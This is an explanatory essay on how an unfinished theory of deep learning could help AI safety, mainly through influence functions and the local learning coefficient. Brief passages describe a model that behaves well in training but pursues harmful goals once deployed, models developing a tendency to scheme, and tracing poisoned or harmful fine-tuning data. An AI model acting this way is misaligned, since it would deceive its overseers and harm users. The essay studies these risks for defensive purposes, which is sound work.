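# What an unfinished theory of deep learning can give AI safety

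## What deep learning theory is, and how an unfinished one could help safety

Deep learning theory is the attempt to predict mathematically how neural networks train, what they learn and how they generalise (behave on inputs absent from their training data). It is about as old as machine learning and remains unfinished. Engineers build neural networks, including the large language models behind chatbots, mostly by trial and error. Some researchers want the theory to help with AI safety, and a number of them argue that the work is worthwhile even if nobody ever completes it, because it produces useful by-products. These include influence functions, which estimate how much a single training example contributed to something a model does; the local learning coefficient, which measures how complex a trained network is; and rules for running small experiments whose results carry over to large models.

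### How a network learns

A neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights. A large language model has billions of them. Text goes in, and a prediction of the next token (a word or a piece of one) comes out. The loss is a single number for how bad those predictions are across the training data, and training pushes it down step by step. At each step the computer calculates the gradient, the direction in which a change to the weights would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

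$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here θ stands for all the weights, L for the loss, and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Each step normally uses a small random batch of examples instead of the whole dataset, which is why the method is called stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during training.

Language models are trained in stages. Pretraining uses an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet, and gives the model most of its knowledge. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as demonstrations of helpful answers. Developers use fine-tuning and related methods, together called "post-training", to turn a text predictor into an assistant that refuses to help with crimes. In *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, a talk on why safety needs theory, Hoogland (2025)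 said that the methods for aligning a model (getting it to try to do what people want) are the same ones that make it more capable, with different data. For example, rewarding a model for answers that pass an automatic check in mathematics teaches it to reason, while rewarding it for answers that people prefer teaches it to be polite. If that is right, alignment in practice means choosing training data, and we need to understand how data changes a network.

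*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) stresses that researchers know the update rule exactly and can record every weight, gradient and loss value during training. A theory is hard to develop because billions of weights affect one another over a very long run, and no one has yet found a simple description of the data.

### Same training score, different behaviour

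Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, give the main reason why safety researchers care about deep learning theory. Two networks can do equally well on the training data while computing their answers in fundamentally different ways, and they may then behave differently on new kinds of input. The worst case is a model that behaves well throughout training but pursues something harmful once it is in use. Testing catches only some of these differences, because a test is also a finite set of inputs and both networks can pass it.

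UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), starts from the same problem. Infinitely many functions fit any training set, and the "inductive bias" of the set-up selects among them. This bias is the tendency to favour some functions over others that comes from the optimiser, the architecture, the order of the data and so on.

There is some direct evidence that data alone does not determine the outcome of training. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared language models that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes the starting weights and other chance elements of a run. Early in training, the models' next-token predictions quickly became more alike, then diverged sharply. The larger models' predictions slowly converged again, but the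 smaller models' never did. So the problem may shrink with scale, at least on average and for ordinary text. This is only mildly comforting, because many large networks could agree with one another and all have learned the same unintended thing.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also make a sharper argument, which survives even if the data single out the intended behaviour as the best possible solution. Training may still settle on something simpler. To show how, they use a result from Bayesian statistics, in which a learner spreads its belief over all possible weights and updates it as examples come in. To a good approximation, such a learner prefers whichever solution w has the lower value of

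$$n\,L(w) + \lambda(w)\log n$$

where n is the number of training examples, L(w) is the loss, and λ(w) measures how complex the solution is (this is the local learning coefficient again). Suppose, with numbers made up for illustration, that the intended solution has a loss lower by 0.01 but a complexity higher by 10. The simple, wrong solution then wins for as long as n / log n stays below 10 / 0.01 = 1,000, which works out at about 9,100 examples. With more data than that the intended solution takes over. Given enough data, then, developers get what they asked for, and short of that they may get a simplification of it. Human values are full of edge cases and fine distinctions, so a rule of thumb that complies on most training inputs could easily be the simpler solution.

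How far this carries over to real training is uncertain, because SGD is not a Bayesian learner. Hoogland concedes this gap, and *You Are What You Eat* offers the argument as a proof of concept. Its best supporting case is an experiment by Carroll and colleagues (2025), who trained transformers, the architecture behind language models, to solve small regression problems. For intermediate numbers of training tasks, the networks first approached a general method that works on any problem of the type, and only later moved to a more complex solution that memorised the training tasks and had a lower loss. The formula predicts this order. Here the simpler solution was the one most people would want. Simplicity is therefore not a problem in itself, but nobody can yet tell in advance which solution a given run will reach.

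A complete predictive theory would let developers work out from a dataset and a training recipe what sort of model they would get, before training it. For example, UK AISI suggests that developers could forecast when a model is likely to develop a tendency to scheme, or know which learning-rate schedule would lead it towards harmful behaviour, and so intervene before training ends.

### Two programmes

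No existing research programme is close to that, and the larger of the two most relevant here does not quite aim for it. In April 2026, Simon, Kunin and twelve co-authors at American universities and research institutes proposed the name "learning mechanics" for a theory, modelled on physics, that they see emerging from several lines of work. Theorists solve simplified networks exactly, such as "deep linear" networks, which leave out the nonlinear steps, and study what happens as a network becomes infinitely wide. They look for simple laws, such as the scaling laws by which loss falls smoothly as models, data and computing power grow. They also try to separate the effects of hyperparameters, the settings engineers choose before training, and collect behaviour that recurs across systems. For example, image generators with quite different architectures produce nearly identical pictures from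 the same random noise.

Simon and colleagues want a theory that accurately predicts coarse, average quantities, and they say it should not try to describe everything. On its own, they write, it will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning. A finished learning mechanics might therefore predict a model's loss or its best learning rate without showing whether the model lies. For such questions they look to mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse-engineer what goes on inside trained networks, which learning mechanics would give firmer foundations. Their other safety argument is that a technology is hard to regulate when nobody can clearly describe it. Average-case predictions also give little assurance when an attacker can push a model into rare, dangerous states, a limit that UK AISI raises in another context.

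The other programme is singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe has developed for more than two decades. Classical statistics assumes that one best setting of the weights exists. In a neural network, many different settings compute the same function, so the bottom of the loss landscape is a connected region with a complicated shape, where the weights can move without changing the loss. This difference may help explain why models with billions of weights often generalise well, a long-standing puzzle because classical statistics predicts that they should memorise their data and generalise badly. Singular learning theory replaces the raw count of weights with a measure of effective complexity, which can be far smaller. It also describes training as a series of abrupt transitions from one kind of solution to another. Roughly, learning mechanics studies how the weights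 move under the actual training rule, while singular learning theory starts from an idealised Bayesian learner and tries to explain training from the geometry of the loss. Simon and colleagues see the two as pursuing the same goal with different tools.

### Why a partial theory might be enough

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* includes the case for by-products among its replies to sceptics. One objection is that competent people have tried for decades and failed. Simon and colleagues answer that the large systems worth explaining are recent, that the field has grown and drawn in physicists and neuroscientists, and that major sciences have usually taken decades anyway. These points are reasonable, but they show only that past failure is weak evidence against a theory. Another objection is that a model's high-level behaviour is what matters. They reply that deep learning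 needs its physics, its biology and its psychology, and that these can support one another. Some sceptics would prefer a theory of data, and they answer that both are necessary. Others suggest that AI will understand itself before people do. Simon and colleagues expect the breakthroughs to come from human scientists working with AI, and add that human oversight will need a theory that humans can read.

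Simon and colleagues grant the most important objection here, which is that theorists understand only very primitive objects, nothing like a large language model. In the near term, they hope for what they call "local theories", which explain small pieces of deep learning and are useful without explaining the whole model. They see this happening already in scaling laws, rules for scaling hyperparameters, methods of training-data attribution (estimating which examples produced a given behaviour), and optimisers that theory helped to motivate.

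The same paper gives reasons to be cautious about this list. It calls the scaling laws "empirical" and says that no framework can reliably predict their exponents from first principles in realistic settings. It also says that why some optimisers beat others "remains fundamentally unclear". The mathematics behind hyperparameter scaling describes very wide networks and does not fully explain how well the method works at ordinary widths. Of the four tools, only attribution bears directly on a safety question; the others mainly help people train models well and cheaply. The tools can still be useful, but how much the theory contributes to each is uncertain.

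A second version of the argument comes from Resolution, a nonprofit that has committed a good deal to it. Resolution launched in June 2026 as Sequent and changed its name two weeks later because a formal-verification startup was already called that (*Geoffrey Irving's Shortform*). Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, leads it. The other founders come from AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, a small research group that applies singular learning theory to alignment. They include Hoogland and the mathematician Daniel Murfet, who both co-wrote *You Are What You Eat*.

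In its launch post, Resolution says that a very complete theory of deep learning would make certain alignment problems trivial, since developers could rule out some outcomes from the training data and the optimisation process alone. But Resolution is "not aiming at a complete understanding". It thinks a better understanding is enough to improve alignment at the leading companies in the near term, for example through changes to post-training. The post also argues, as Simon and colleagues do not, that partial success in one field can fill a gap left by partial success in another. One example is debate, a proposed method of supervision in which AI systems argue against each other so that a weaker judge can reach the truth. Theorists may prove that debate is safe once the debaters settle into a certain equilibrium. The proof is of little use if ordinary training never reaches that equilibrium,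 and learning theory might help establish whether it does. The idea is attractive, but Resolution only expects such combinations and gives no finished example.

Resolution announced in July 2026 that it had a $160 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, its only funder at the start. Of that, $108 million is firm and $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. The grant is the funder's largest ever for AI safety, according to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, and nearly equals the $168 million it committed to all technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024. Timaeus, by comparison, had about $2.5 million for 2025. Within a couple of months of its founding, Resolution had merged with Timaeus and was approaching 30 staff, as Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445* reported. Only part of the grant is for learning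 theory, since Resolution's portfolio also includes game theory, methods of supervision and other work.

So far, there is little evidence that deep learning theory makes frontier models safer. Timaeus (2025) reported that its experiments had confirmed basic predictions of singular learning theory in small networks and that its measurements now ran on models with billions of weights. It said that this did not yet establish any benefit for safety, and it aimed to show concrete improvements on current frontier models within six to twelve months. The following year, Resolution wrote in its launch post that no existing nonprofit working on alignment theory had yet affected how deep learning works at frontier scale.

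### The steam-engine comparison

Supporters of theory often cite the history of steam power, which Hoogland recounts at length. In 1817 a steamboat's boiler exploded at Norwich and killed ten people. A parliamentary select committee then recommended safety valves, pressure tests before use, and wrought iron instead of cast iron. Engineers knew from experience that higher pressures and temperatures gave better engines, so pressures were going to rise. Thermodynamics, which explained heat and work, came two to five decades later. Hoogland sees the same pattern in AI today, with guardrails as the safety valves, tests for dangerous capabilities as the pressure tests, and scaling laws that predict better performance but not where things will break. *You Are What You Eat* draws the lesson that theory becomes critical for safety once a technology operates far outside familiar conditions, and gives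 nuclear reactors as a later example.

The history shows that people can build a powerful machine long before they understand it, and that a useful theory can follow. It is much weaker evidence that safety has to wait for the theory. Every measure on the committee's list was practical and came before the theory. Safety in Engineering's *Learning from Ignorance* (2022), a short history of pressure-vessel failures, describes progress from the second half of the nineteenth century onwards as "largely empirical" for many decades, with designers and operators learning from accidents, even though thermodynamics was by then taking shape or already established. But it also attributes the high accident rate of earlier times to boilers having come before a robust understanding of them, so it gives little support to tinkering without theory.

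When a boiler exploded, other engineers survived to study the wreck, and they kept recovering from such failures. Someone who thinks a failure of very advanced AI could be beyond recovery therefore has a reason to want theory that the history of steam doesn't provide. Thermodynamics also took decades to develop, while Resolution believes that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, may arrive within a few years. Finally, the science that helped the engineers was mature, so the comparison offers no evidence about the value of an unfinished one.

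### What the evidence has to bear out

Without the analogy, the case for an unfinished theory rests on three claims.

1. The by-products work on safety tasks, such as finding the training data behind a harmful behaviour.
2. They depend on the theory, in the sense that without it they would have come later, worked worse or never appeared.
3. They are worth more than what the same effort would otherwise buy.

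Each can fail while the others hold. A method may match its own mathematics on a small network and still miss poisoned data in a large one. Or it may work well but have needed little theory; *Quick Paper Review*, a critical response to Simon and colleagues, argues that even their best practical example could have come from experiment or simple toy models. And a tool that works and needed the theory may still not have been worth its makers' time, because they could have been doing something else. Resolution's launch post acknowledges, in discussing hiring, that experienced researchers are scarce and that the new organisation may be recruiting the same people other alignment groups need in order to start.

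## Influence functions: estimating what each training example did

Influence functions are the easiest of these by-products to check, because each estimate has a right answer. Suppose a model gives dangerous advice and a developer suspects that one training document is the cause. The developer could retrain the model without that document and see whether the advice changes. The leave-one-out question is what the model would do if that example had been missing. Answering it directly for every example in a fine-tuning set of 100,000 would take 100,000 complete training runs, and doing the same for a pretraining corpus is far from feasible. An influence function estimates the answer from the already trained model.

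### The formula

The trick is to change the example's importance slightly instead of deleting it. Write L for the average loss over n training examples and ℓ(z) for the loss on one example z, and give z a little extra importance ε. The best weights then depend on ε:

$$\theta(\varepsilon) = \arg\min_\theta\,\big[\,L(\theta) + \varepsilon\,\ell(z,\theta)\,\big]$$

Setting ε to 0 gives the ordinary trained model, and setting it to −1/n removes z altogether. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so

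$$\nabla L(\theta(\varepsilon)) + \varepsilon\,\nabla \ell(z,\theta(\varepsilon)) = 0$$

Differentiating with respect to ε at ε = 0 gives

$$H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla\ell(z) = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z)$$

Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of L, which describes how the loss curves around the trained weights. The developer wants to know about some query q, such as the loss on the dangerous answer. The chain rule carries the shift in the weights over to the query:

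$$I(z,q) = -\,\nabla\ell(q)^{\top} H^{-1}\,\nabla\ell(z)$$

Multiplying by −1/n gives the estimated effect of removing z. The gradient of z describes how z pushes on the weights. The inverse Hessian converts that push into a change in the weights, which is large in directions where the loss is nearly flat and small where it curves steeply. The gradient of the query measures how much that change affects q.

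For example, suppose a model has a single weight θ, its data are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and 10, and its loss on each number x is (θ − x)²/2. The best fit is the mean, 4, and the Hessian is 1. The gradient for the example 10 is 4 − 10 = −6, so the formula predicts that removing it will change the fit by −6/4 = −1.5, to 2.5. The actual fit after removal is 2, the mean of 1, 2 and 3.

The error arises because the formula approximates a curve with a straight line. The exact solution for this model is θ(ε) = (4 + 10ε)/(1 + ε), and the formula follows its tangent at ε = 0 to ε = −1/4. Removing the 10 also removes a quarter of the loss's curvature, but the formula still uses the old Hessian. For the removal of one of n numbers from a mean, the predicted change is always (n − 1)/n of the true change, which is 75% with four numbers and 99.9% with a thousand. First-order error is therefore minor for one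 example among many, but it can become serious when a developer removes a large share of the data at once.

This derivation comes from robust statistics, the study of estimates that a few bad observations cannot badly distort, and is not specific to neural networks. Frank Hampel set out the influence curve in that field in 1974. In 1977 R. Dennis Cook introduced a closely related diagnostic for regression, now known as Cook's distance, which measures how far the fitted values move when one observation is dropped. Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought influence functions to deep learning in 2017. *A Survey of Data Attribution* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Koh and Liang found the formula still worked reasonably well on networks that broke its assumptions, although they tested only small ones.

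### What the estimates mean when the assumptions fail

The derivation assumes that the weights are exactly at a minimum and that the Hessian is invertible. Developers often stop training before a minimum, to save money or because stopping early helps the model generalise. A neural network's loss is also flat in many directions, which is the starting point of singular learning theory, and it curves downwards in some. Koh and Liang used "damping", which adds a small constant to the Hessian's diagonal so that an inverse exists. Damping works, but the results are sensitive to the constant, and there is usually no ground truth to tune it against. Other researchers replace the Hessian with a related matrix that has no negative curvature, either the Fisher information matrix or the Gauss–Newton matrix.

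Then there is chance: the effect of one missing example can easily be smaller than the effect of a new random seed.

Juhan Bae and colleagues argued in 2022 that, with the usual repairs, the formula approximates the effect of changing an example's importance while holding the model close to its current predictions. It no longer estimates the effect of retraining the model without that example. The repaired formula still answers a sensible question about a trained model, but a different one from the developer's.

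Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, offer a more favourable reading. They treat training as drawing one model at random from a distribution of possible models, and ask how the whole distribution moves when an example goes missing. To connect this with the formula, they follow the effect of an example through training step by step. Let r be the sensitivity of the weights to reducing the importance of z. If every step uses the whole dataset, it obeys

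$$r_{t+1} = (I - \eta H_t)\,r_t + \eta\,\nabla\ell(z,\theta_t)$$

The last term is the effect that z adds at this step, and the factor in front of r shrinks earlier effects according to the curvature of the loss. For the four numbers above, r settles at −6, and dividing by 4 gives −1.5 again. So following the training run exactly gives the same estimate as the influence function, with the same first-order error.

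Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove a general version for stochastic gradient descent. If the learning rate decays suitably and the run settles in a local minimum, the sensitivity converges to the influence function plus a part along the flat directions. The minimum need not be unique, but the proof requires other conditions, for instance that z does not push the parameters along the flat directions. In a small network that predicts the strength of concrete, the correlation between the two estimates rose to about 90% late in training, and the part along the flat directions hardly affected the predictions. Training for large language models stops before they settle, so the theorem gives reason to expect the formula to be informative for them but does not guarantee it.

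This reading also explains why influence functions often fail to predict the result of retraining without one example, a failure that led some researchers to conclude that they do not work. Mlodozeniec and colleagues reply that removing one example changes the distribution so little that detecting the change takes many retrained models, and that common methods do approximate it once there are enough. They also show that an average can miss some effects of removing an example. In a toy regression, removing one point changed the mean prediction most, but removing a different point made the predictions most erratic. A developer worried about a rare bad training run might care more about the second point.

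### Making the calculation affordable

A model with a billion weights has a Hessian with 10¹⁸ entries, too many to store, let alone invert. Most work on influence functions since 2017 has gone into ways to avoid computing the full matrix.

The best-known method is EK-FAC, short for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature. It starts from the Fisher matrix, an average of products of gradients, and ignores all interaction between layers, which leaves one block per layer. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs the block still has a trillion entries. However, the gradient of such a layer on one input is a product of two short vectors, the layer's inputs and the gradient at its outputs. If the two vary independently, the block splits into two matrices of a million entries each:

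$$G \approx A \otimes S, \qquad G^{-1} \approx A^{-1} \otimes S^{-1}$$

Inverting A and S separately takes little compute. The independence assumption is not strictly true, so EK-FAC corrects for it by finding the main directions of A and S, then remeasuring how strongly the gradients vary along each combination. This takes another pass over the training data. It gives a provably better approximation of the matrix, but it is less clear whether it gives better attributions. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, saw no clear gain and used plain K-FAC, which omits this correction.

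In 2023 Roger Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC on language models with up to 52 billion weights, making influence functions practical for large models for the first time. They still had to limit the calculation to the feed-forward layers, leaving out attention, and use keyword matching to choose which training sequences to score. Much of the influence they found followed overlap in wording, but more abstract connections appeared in larger models.

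TracIn, which Garima Pruthi and colleagues introduced in 2020, drops the Hessian completely. One training step on z with learning rate η changes the loss on q by roughly

$$-\eta\,\nabla\ell(z)\cdot\nabla\ell(q)$$

Adding this up over the steps that used z gives z's total contribution, which TracIn approximates using a few saved checkpoints. With only the final checkpoint, TracIn reduces to gradient similarity, which compares the updates that two examples would cause. TracIn's weakness is that it treats the effect of every update as permanent, because it lacks the factor (I − ηH) from the equation above, through which later training reduces earlier effects. On the four numbers, its estimate would keep growing for as long as training continued.

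Another way to reduce the computation is random projection, which multiplies each gradient by a random matrix to compress billions of numbers into a few thousand. This approximately preserves the inner products between gradients, by a 1984 result in geometry called the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. The Hessian of the compressed problem is small enough to invert, but the method loses any effect of the curvature that points outside the random subspace.

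TRAK, published by Sung Min Park and colleagues in 2023, combines random projection with an idea from deep learning theory. In 2018 Arthur Jacot and colleagues proved that, under a certain scaling, the weights of an infinitely wide network hardly move during training. The network then behaves like a linear model in which each input's features are the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. The inner product of two such gradients is the neural tangent kernel. Statisticians already had good formulas for estimating how leaving out one training example changes a linear model. TRAK measures a model's output as the log-odds of the correct answer and uses the gradient of that output at the trained weights as the features. It then projects the features at random, applies the leave-one-out formula for logistic regression, and averages the scores over several trained models. Jacot's theorem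 doesn't guarantee that this linear approximation is accurate, because real networks have finite width, their weights do move, and TRAK linearises around the trained weights rather than the initial ones.

### Scoring the estimates, and the arrival of MAGIC

The standard test is the linear datamodeling score, or LDS, which works as follows.

1. Draw several hundred random subsets of the training data, each leaving out, say, 1% of it.
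2. Train a model on each subset and record its loss on the query.
3. Predict each of those losses by adding up the influence scores of the missing examples.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between predicted and actual losses, and average over queries.

A score of 1 means that the method ranks the retrained models perfectly, and 0 means that its ranking is no better than guessing. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 labelled pictures. With 1% of the data removed, MAGIC scored 0.96, while the best earlier methods scored about 0.25. They also fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with two billion weights, using LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. MAGIC scored 0.97 on this model, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than guessing.

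MAGIC calculates the derivative of the final model's output with respect to the importance of every training example, without approximating a Hessian. It does this by applying the chain rule backwards through the whole training run. Storing every intermediate state of the model would take too much memory, so the underlying algorithm, REPLAY, keeps a few checkpoints and reruns the training steps between them to recover the states in between. For a training run of T steps, this takes about T + T log T steps of computation. In practice, calculating the influence of all the training examples on one query takes three to five times as much computation as training the model.

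"Exact" here means the exact derivative, so MAGIC still has the same kind of first-order error as the mean example. Its scores fall as more training data is removed, quite visibly by the time 20% is gone. The training procedure also has to be smooth, meaning that a small change in an example's importance never changes the derivative wildly. Many ordinary training recipes need adjusting to meet this condition.

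The comparison somewhat favors MAGIC because Ilyas and Engstrom fix the random seed and predict how that particular run would have gone, while the older methods are meant to predict the average over runs. A fixed seed is the right choice for a developer investigating one misbehaving model. Someone who wants to predict a fresh run on cleaned data has to average over seeds, which multiplies the compute required.

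When there are many queries, the main obstacle is the amount of computation, since each query needs its own backward pass. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026), which Ilyas co-wrote, introduces SPELL, a method for sharing passes between queries. One backward pass can handle any weighted sum of queries, so SPELL chooses informative sums and reconstructs the individual influences from the results. It beat every practical alternative tested once the number of passes reached a fifth of the number of queries. The table gives LDS for 500 queries with 1% of the data missing. The language model is small, with 92 million weights, and was fine-tuned on 2,048 examples.

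| Method | Backward passes | Image classifier | Small language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 500 | 0.91 | 0.995 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| SPELL | 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Random sums of queries | 50 | 0.25 | 0.32 |

So there is still no way to get MAGIC's accuracy for hundreds of separate outputs without a lot of compute. Safety work may often not need that many, because if a developer can express a bad behaviour as a single number, such as the average loss over a set of harmful answers, one backward pass is enough. Scale is the larger gap. The biggest model in either paper has two billion weights, and for language models both papers estimate only the effects of fine-tuning examples.

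A high LDS also doesn't prove that a method will find the right documents. The test removes examples at random, whereas a developer wants to remove the few that matter. It also measures loss, which can change without any visible change in behaviour.

### Do influence functions work on large language models?

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that influence functions mostly do not work on large language models. They fine-tuned two seven-billion-weight chat models, Llama 2 and Mistral, on mixtures of harmful and harmless examples. They then checked whether the training example ranked most influential for each harmful answer was also harmful. With equal numbers of harmful and harmless examples, the influence methods were right 82 to 95% of the time. With 20 harmful examples among 250, accuracy on Llama 2 fell to between 0.1% and 7.3%, which is worse than picking at random. On Mistral it was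 10 to 21%. A much simpler method, which compares the models' internal representations of the two texts, was right at least 96% of the time.

The simple method also did better at matching test sentences with training examples of the same emotion or grammatical exercise, and at detecting poisoned data. It was less successful at finding all the harmful examples. In the hardest mixture, its top-ranked examples included only 51% of the harmful ones for Llama 2 and 16% for Mistral.

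Li and colleagues suggest three causes. First, they argue that damping dominates the Hessian of a model fine-tuned with LoRA, so the inverse is close to a multiple of the identity matrix and the part of the formula that takes the most computation has almost no effect. Second, they point out that nobody can tell when fine-tuning has converged. Third, they say the definition is wrong because changes in the weights do not track changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmful data moved Llama 2's weights as far as fine-tuning on harmless data, but attacks succeeded 91% of the time after harmful fine-tuning and 0.5% of the time after harmless fine-tuning.

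This last argument is weak because it relies on distance, which ignores direction. The influence formula multiplies the movement of the weights by the gradient of the query, so two movements of equal length can have opposite effects. MAGIC's result on Gemma is stronger evidence on the same point. It uses the same definition of influence on a language model fine-tuned with LoRA and predicts the retrained losses almost perfectly, so the trouble in that setting came from the approximations.

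Li and colleagues also did not try EK-FAC or TRAK, and their main tests assume that the most influential examples are the ones in the same category as the query. Harmful requests resemble one another and don't resemble a question about recycling paper, so a method that measures resemblance will do well on these tests whether or not the examples it picks caused the model's behavior. However, they also retrained models on the examples each method selected, and on two of three datasets the simple method's selections produced better models.

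Later work has tested causes more directly. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with four billion weights on invented facts, so they knew exactly which documents it had learned each fact from. Methods that compare representations did badly throughout. The gradient methods also had serious problems. When the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, the share of the right documents that TRAK recovered fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and EK-FAC's share fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Adding irrelevant documents in the same format as the query reduced TRAK's share to nearly zero.

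Yu and colleagues traced much of this to the loss function. Language models train on cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct next token. Its gradient relates to that of the negative log-odds, −log[p/(1 − p)], in this way:

$$\nabla L_{\text{cross-entropy}} = (1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{log-odds}}$$

Once a model has learned a fact well, it assigns a probability close to 1 to the tokens that state the fact, so their gradients are almost zero. Averaging over a whole document then hides the little signal that remains. The remedy is to take gradients of the log-odds and keep only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document. In one hard case, plain gradient similarity went from recovering 1% of the documents to recovering 100% with these changes.

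The new loss also helped on an older benchmark of real facts, where the test was to delete the top-ranked documents, retrain the model, and measure how much its accuracy dropped. The drop grew from 8% to 40% for TRAK. With both changes, it grew from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC, which was the best method before and after. These large gains came from two small changes, neither of which involves a better Hessian.

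Sindlinger and colleagues help to answer whether the Hessian matters at all. They trained pairs of small language models from scratch, one on a full corpus and one on the same corpus with a particular grammatical construction or fact removed. They kept only the test items that the full model got right and the filtered one got wrong, so the missing data must have made the difference. K-FAC was best on all four grammatical constructions, and gradient similarity, which ignores curvature, was the weakest method throughout. This contradicts Li and colleagues' suggestion as a general claim, but both groups could be right about their own settings, since Li and colleagues studied LoRA fine-tuning rather than pretraining.

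The same experiment shows that the method still needs much improvement. Among the ten highest-ranked sentences, the share that contained the construction reached 86% for phrases like "there are few cars" but only 30% for reflexives such as "himself". For facts, the share was at most 35%. Many of the other sentences were still relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" plausibly helps a model learn "the boy hurt himself". BM25, a keyword-ranking formula that search engines have used since the 1990s, found the reflexives perfectly, because the word alone identifies them. It also did very well on Yu and colleagues' invented facts.

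In *Enhancing Training Data Attribution for Large Language Models with Fitting Error Consideration*, Wu, Pang and colleagues (2024) partly address the problem of convergence by subtracting the influence scores of the model before fine-tuning and averaging over several stages of training. When they used this method to trace false statements in a model's summaries back to corrupted training examples, the average AUC, the chance that a detector scores a random bad example above a random good one, was 0.92.

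Still, the methods are not interchangeable, and none is safe to trust on its own. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers reweighted or removed the data. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their preferred claim about the data. A company under investigation for its training data would have an incentive to do this.

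### What comes from statistics and what from theory

The central formula and the idea behind MAGIC both come from the robust statistics of the 1970s. MAGIC calculates Hampel's derivative for a whole training run. The rest of MAGIC is the chain rule, careful memory management and a smoothness condition on training. The Kronecker factorisation in EK-FAC came from research on faster optimisers, and random projection came from geometry.

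Deep learning theory in the narrower sense contributed the neural tangent kernel, which shaped TRAK, a tool that people use. It also explained what influence estimates mean when a network has no single minimum. These explanations came years after Koh and Liang applied the influence formula to networks, so they cannot have produced it, but they help researchers judge which tests are fair. Singular learning theory has led to another variant, the Bayesian influence function, which replaces the inverse Hessian with samples of nearby weights.

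In *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) introduced a competing method, AirRep, that hardly uses the formula. They fine-tuned small language models on 10,000 subsets of data, recorded how each subset affected the loss on test examples, and trained a text encoder to predict the ranking. On four datasets that AirRep had not seen, its average LDS was 0.26, against 0.18 for the best gradient method they tried, and it ran nearly a hundred times faster. Most of its lead in LDS came from two of the datasets, and the methods scored nearly the same on the other two. On the one dataset about safety, AirRep scored 0.46. The best gradient method scored 0.27, as did an ordinary text encoder with no training in attribution.

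## The local learning coefficient: measuring how complex a trained network is

Flat directions in the loss cause problems for influence functions because they leave the Hessian without an inverse, but singular learning theory uses them as information about the model. Its central quantity is the learning coefficient, which Watanabe introduced in 2001 to measure how tightly the data constrain a model's parameters. The local learning coefficient (LLC) is a version that researchers can estimate for a single trained network. They hope it will change when the network starts computing its answers in a new way, even if the change isn't visible in the loss.

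### Why counting weights goes wrong

Suppose a model predicts y = abx, with two adjustable weights a and b, and the data follow y = 6x. Any pair of weights whose product is 6 fits perfectly, such as 2 and 3 or 1 and 6, so the data determine only the product. A model y = cx can represent exactly the same functions with one weight, so measuring complexity by counting weights gives two equivalent models different scores.

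Neural networks are full of this kind of redundancy. For example, if later layers ignore a unit's output, that unit's incoming weights can take any values. So in networks of the same size, a solution that uses few units leaves the weights freer to vary than one that uses all of them. Statisticians call a model "regular" if every setting of the weights gives a different function and every small change in the weights changes the predictions to first order. All other models are "singular", and the classical formulas for complexity don't apply to them.

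### Measuring the room around a solution

The LLC measures how much room the weights have to move without raising the loss much. Let V(ε) be the volume of weight settings near the trained weights w\* whose loss is less than ε above the loss at w\*. The LLC describes how fast V(ε) shrinks as ε shrinks.

If a network has a single weight w and its loss is w², the loss is below ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε, an interval of length 2ε^(1/2). If the loss is w⁴, the interval has length 2ε^(1/4). The LLC is the exponent of ε, which is 1/2 in the first case and 1/4 in the second. Making ε 10,000 times smaller makes the first interval 100 times shorter but the second only 10 times shorter. A weight that has no effect on the loss adds nothing to the exponent.

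Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted Watanabe's general law to the neighbourhood of a single solution:

$$V(\varepsilon) \approx c\,\varepsilon^{\lambda}\,\big(\log\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon}\big)^{m-1}$$

Here λ is the LLC, c is a constant, and m is a whole number that matters less. If there are d weights and the loss rises like w² in each, λ is d/2, half the classical parameter count. Redundancy lowers λ, so the model y = abx above has a λ of 1/2, the same as y = cx, even though it has one more weight. The LLC also measures information, in that halving an already small error ε takes λ more bits to specify the weights.

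The Hessian cannot distinguish all of these cases. If the loss is w⁴, its second derivative at zero is zero, the same as for a weight that doesn't affect the loss, but the LLC is 1/4 for the first weight and 0 for the second. This is the main theoretical reason to prefer the LLC to measures of curvature.

### How complexity competes with accuracy

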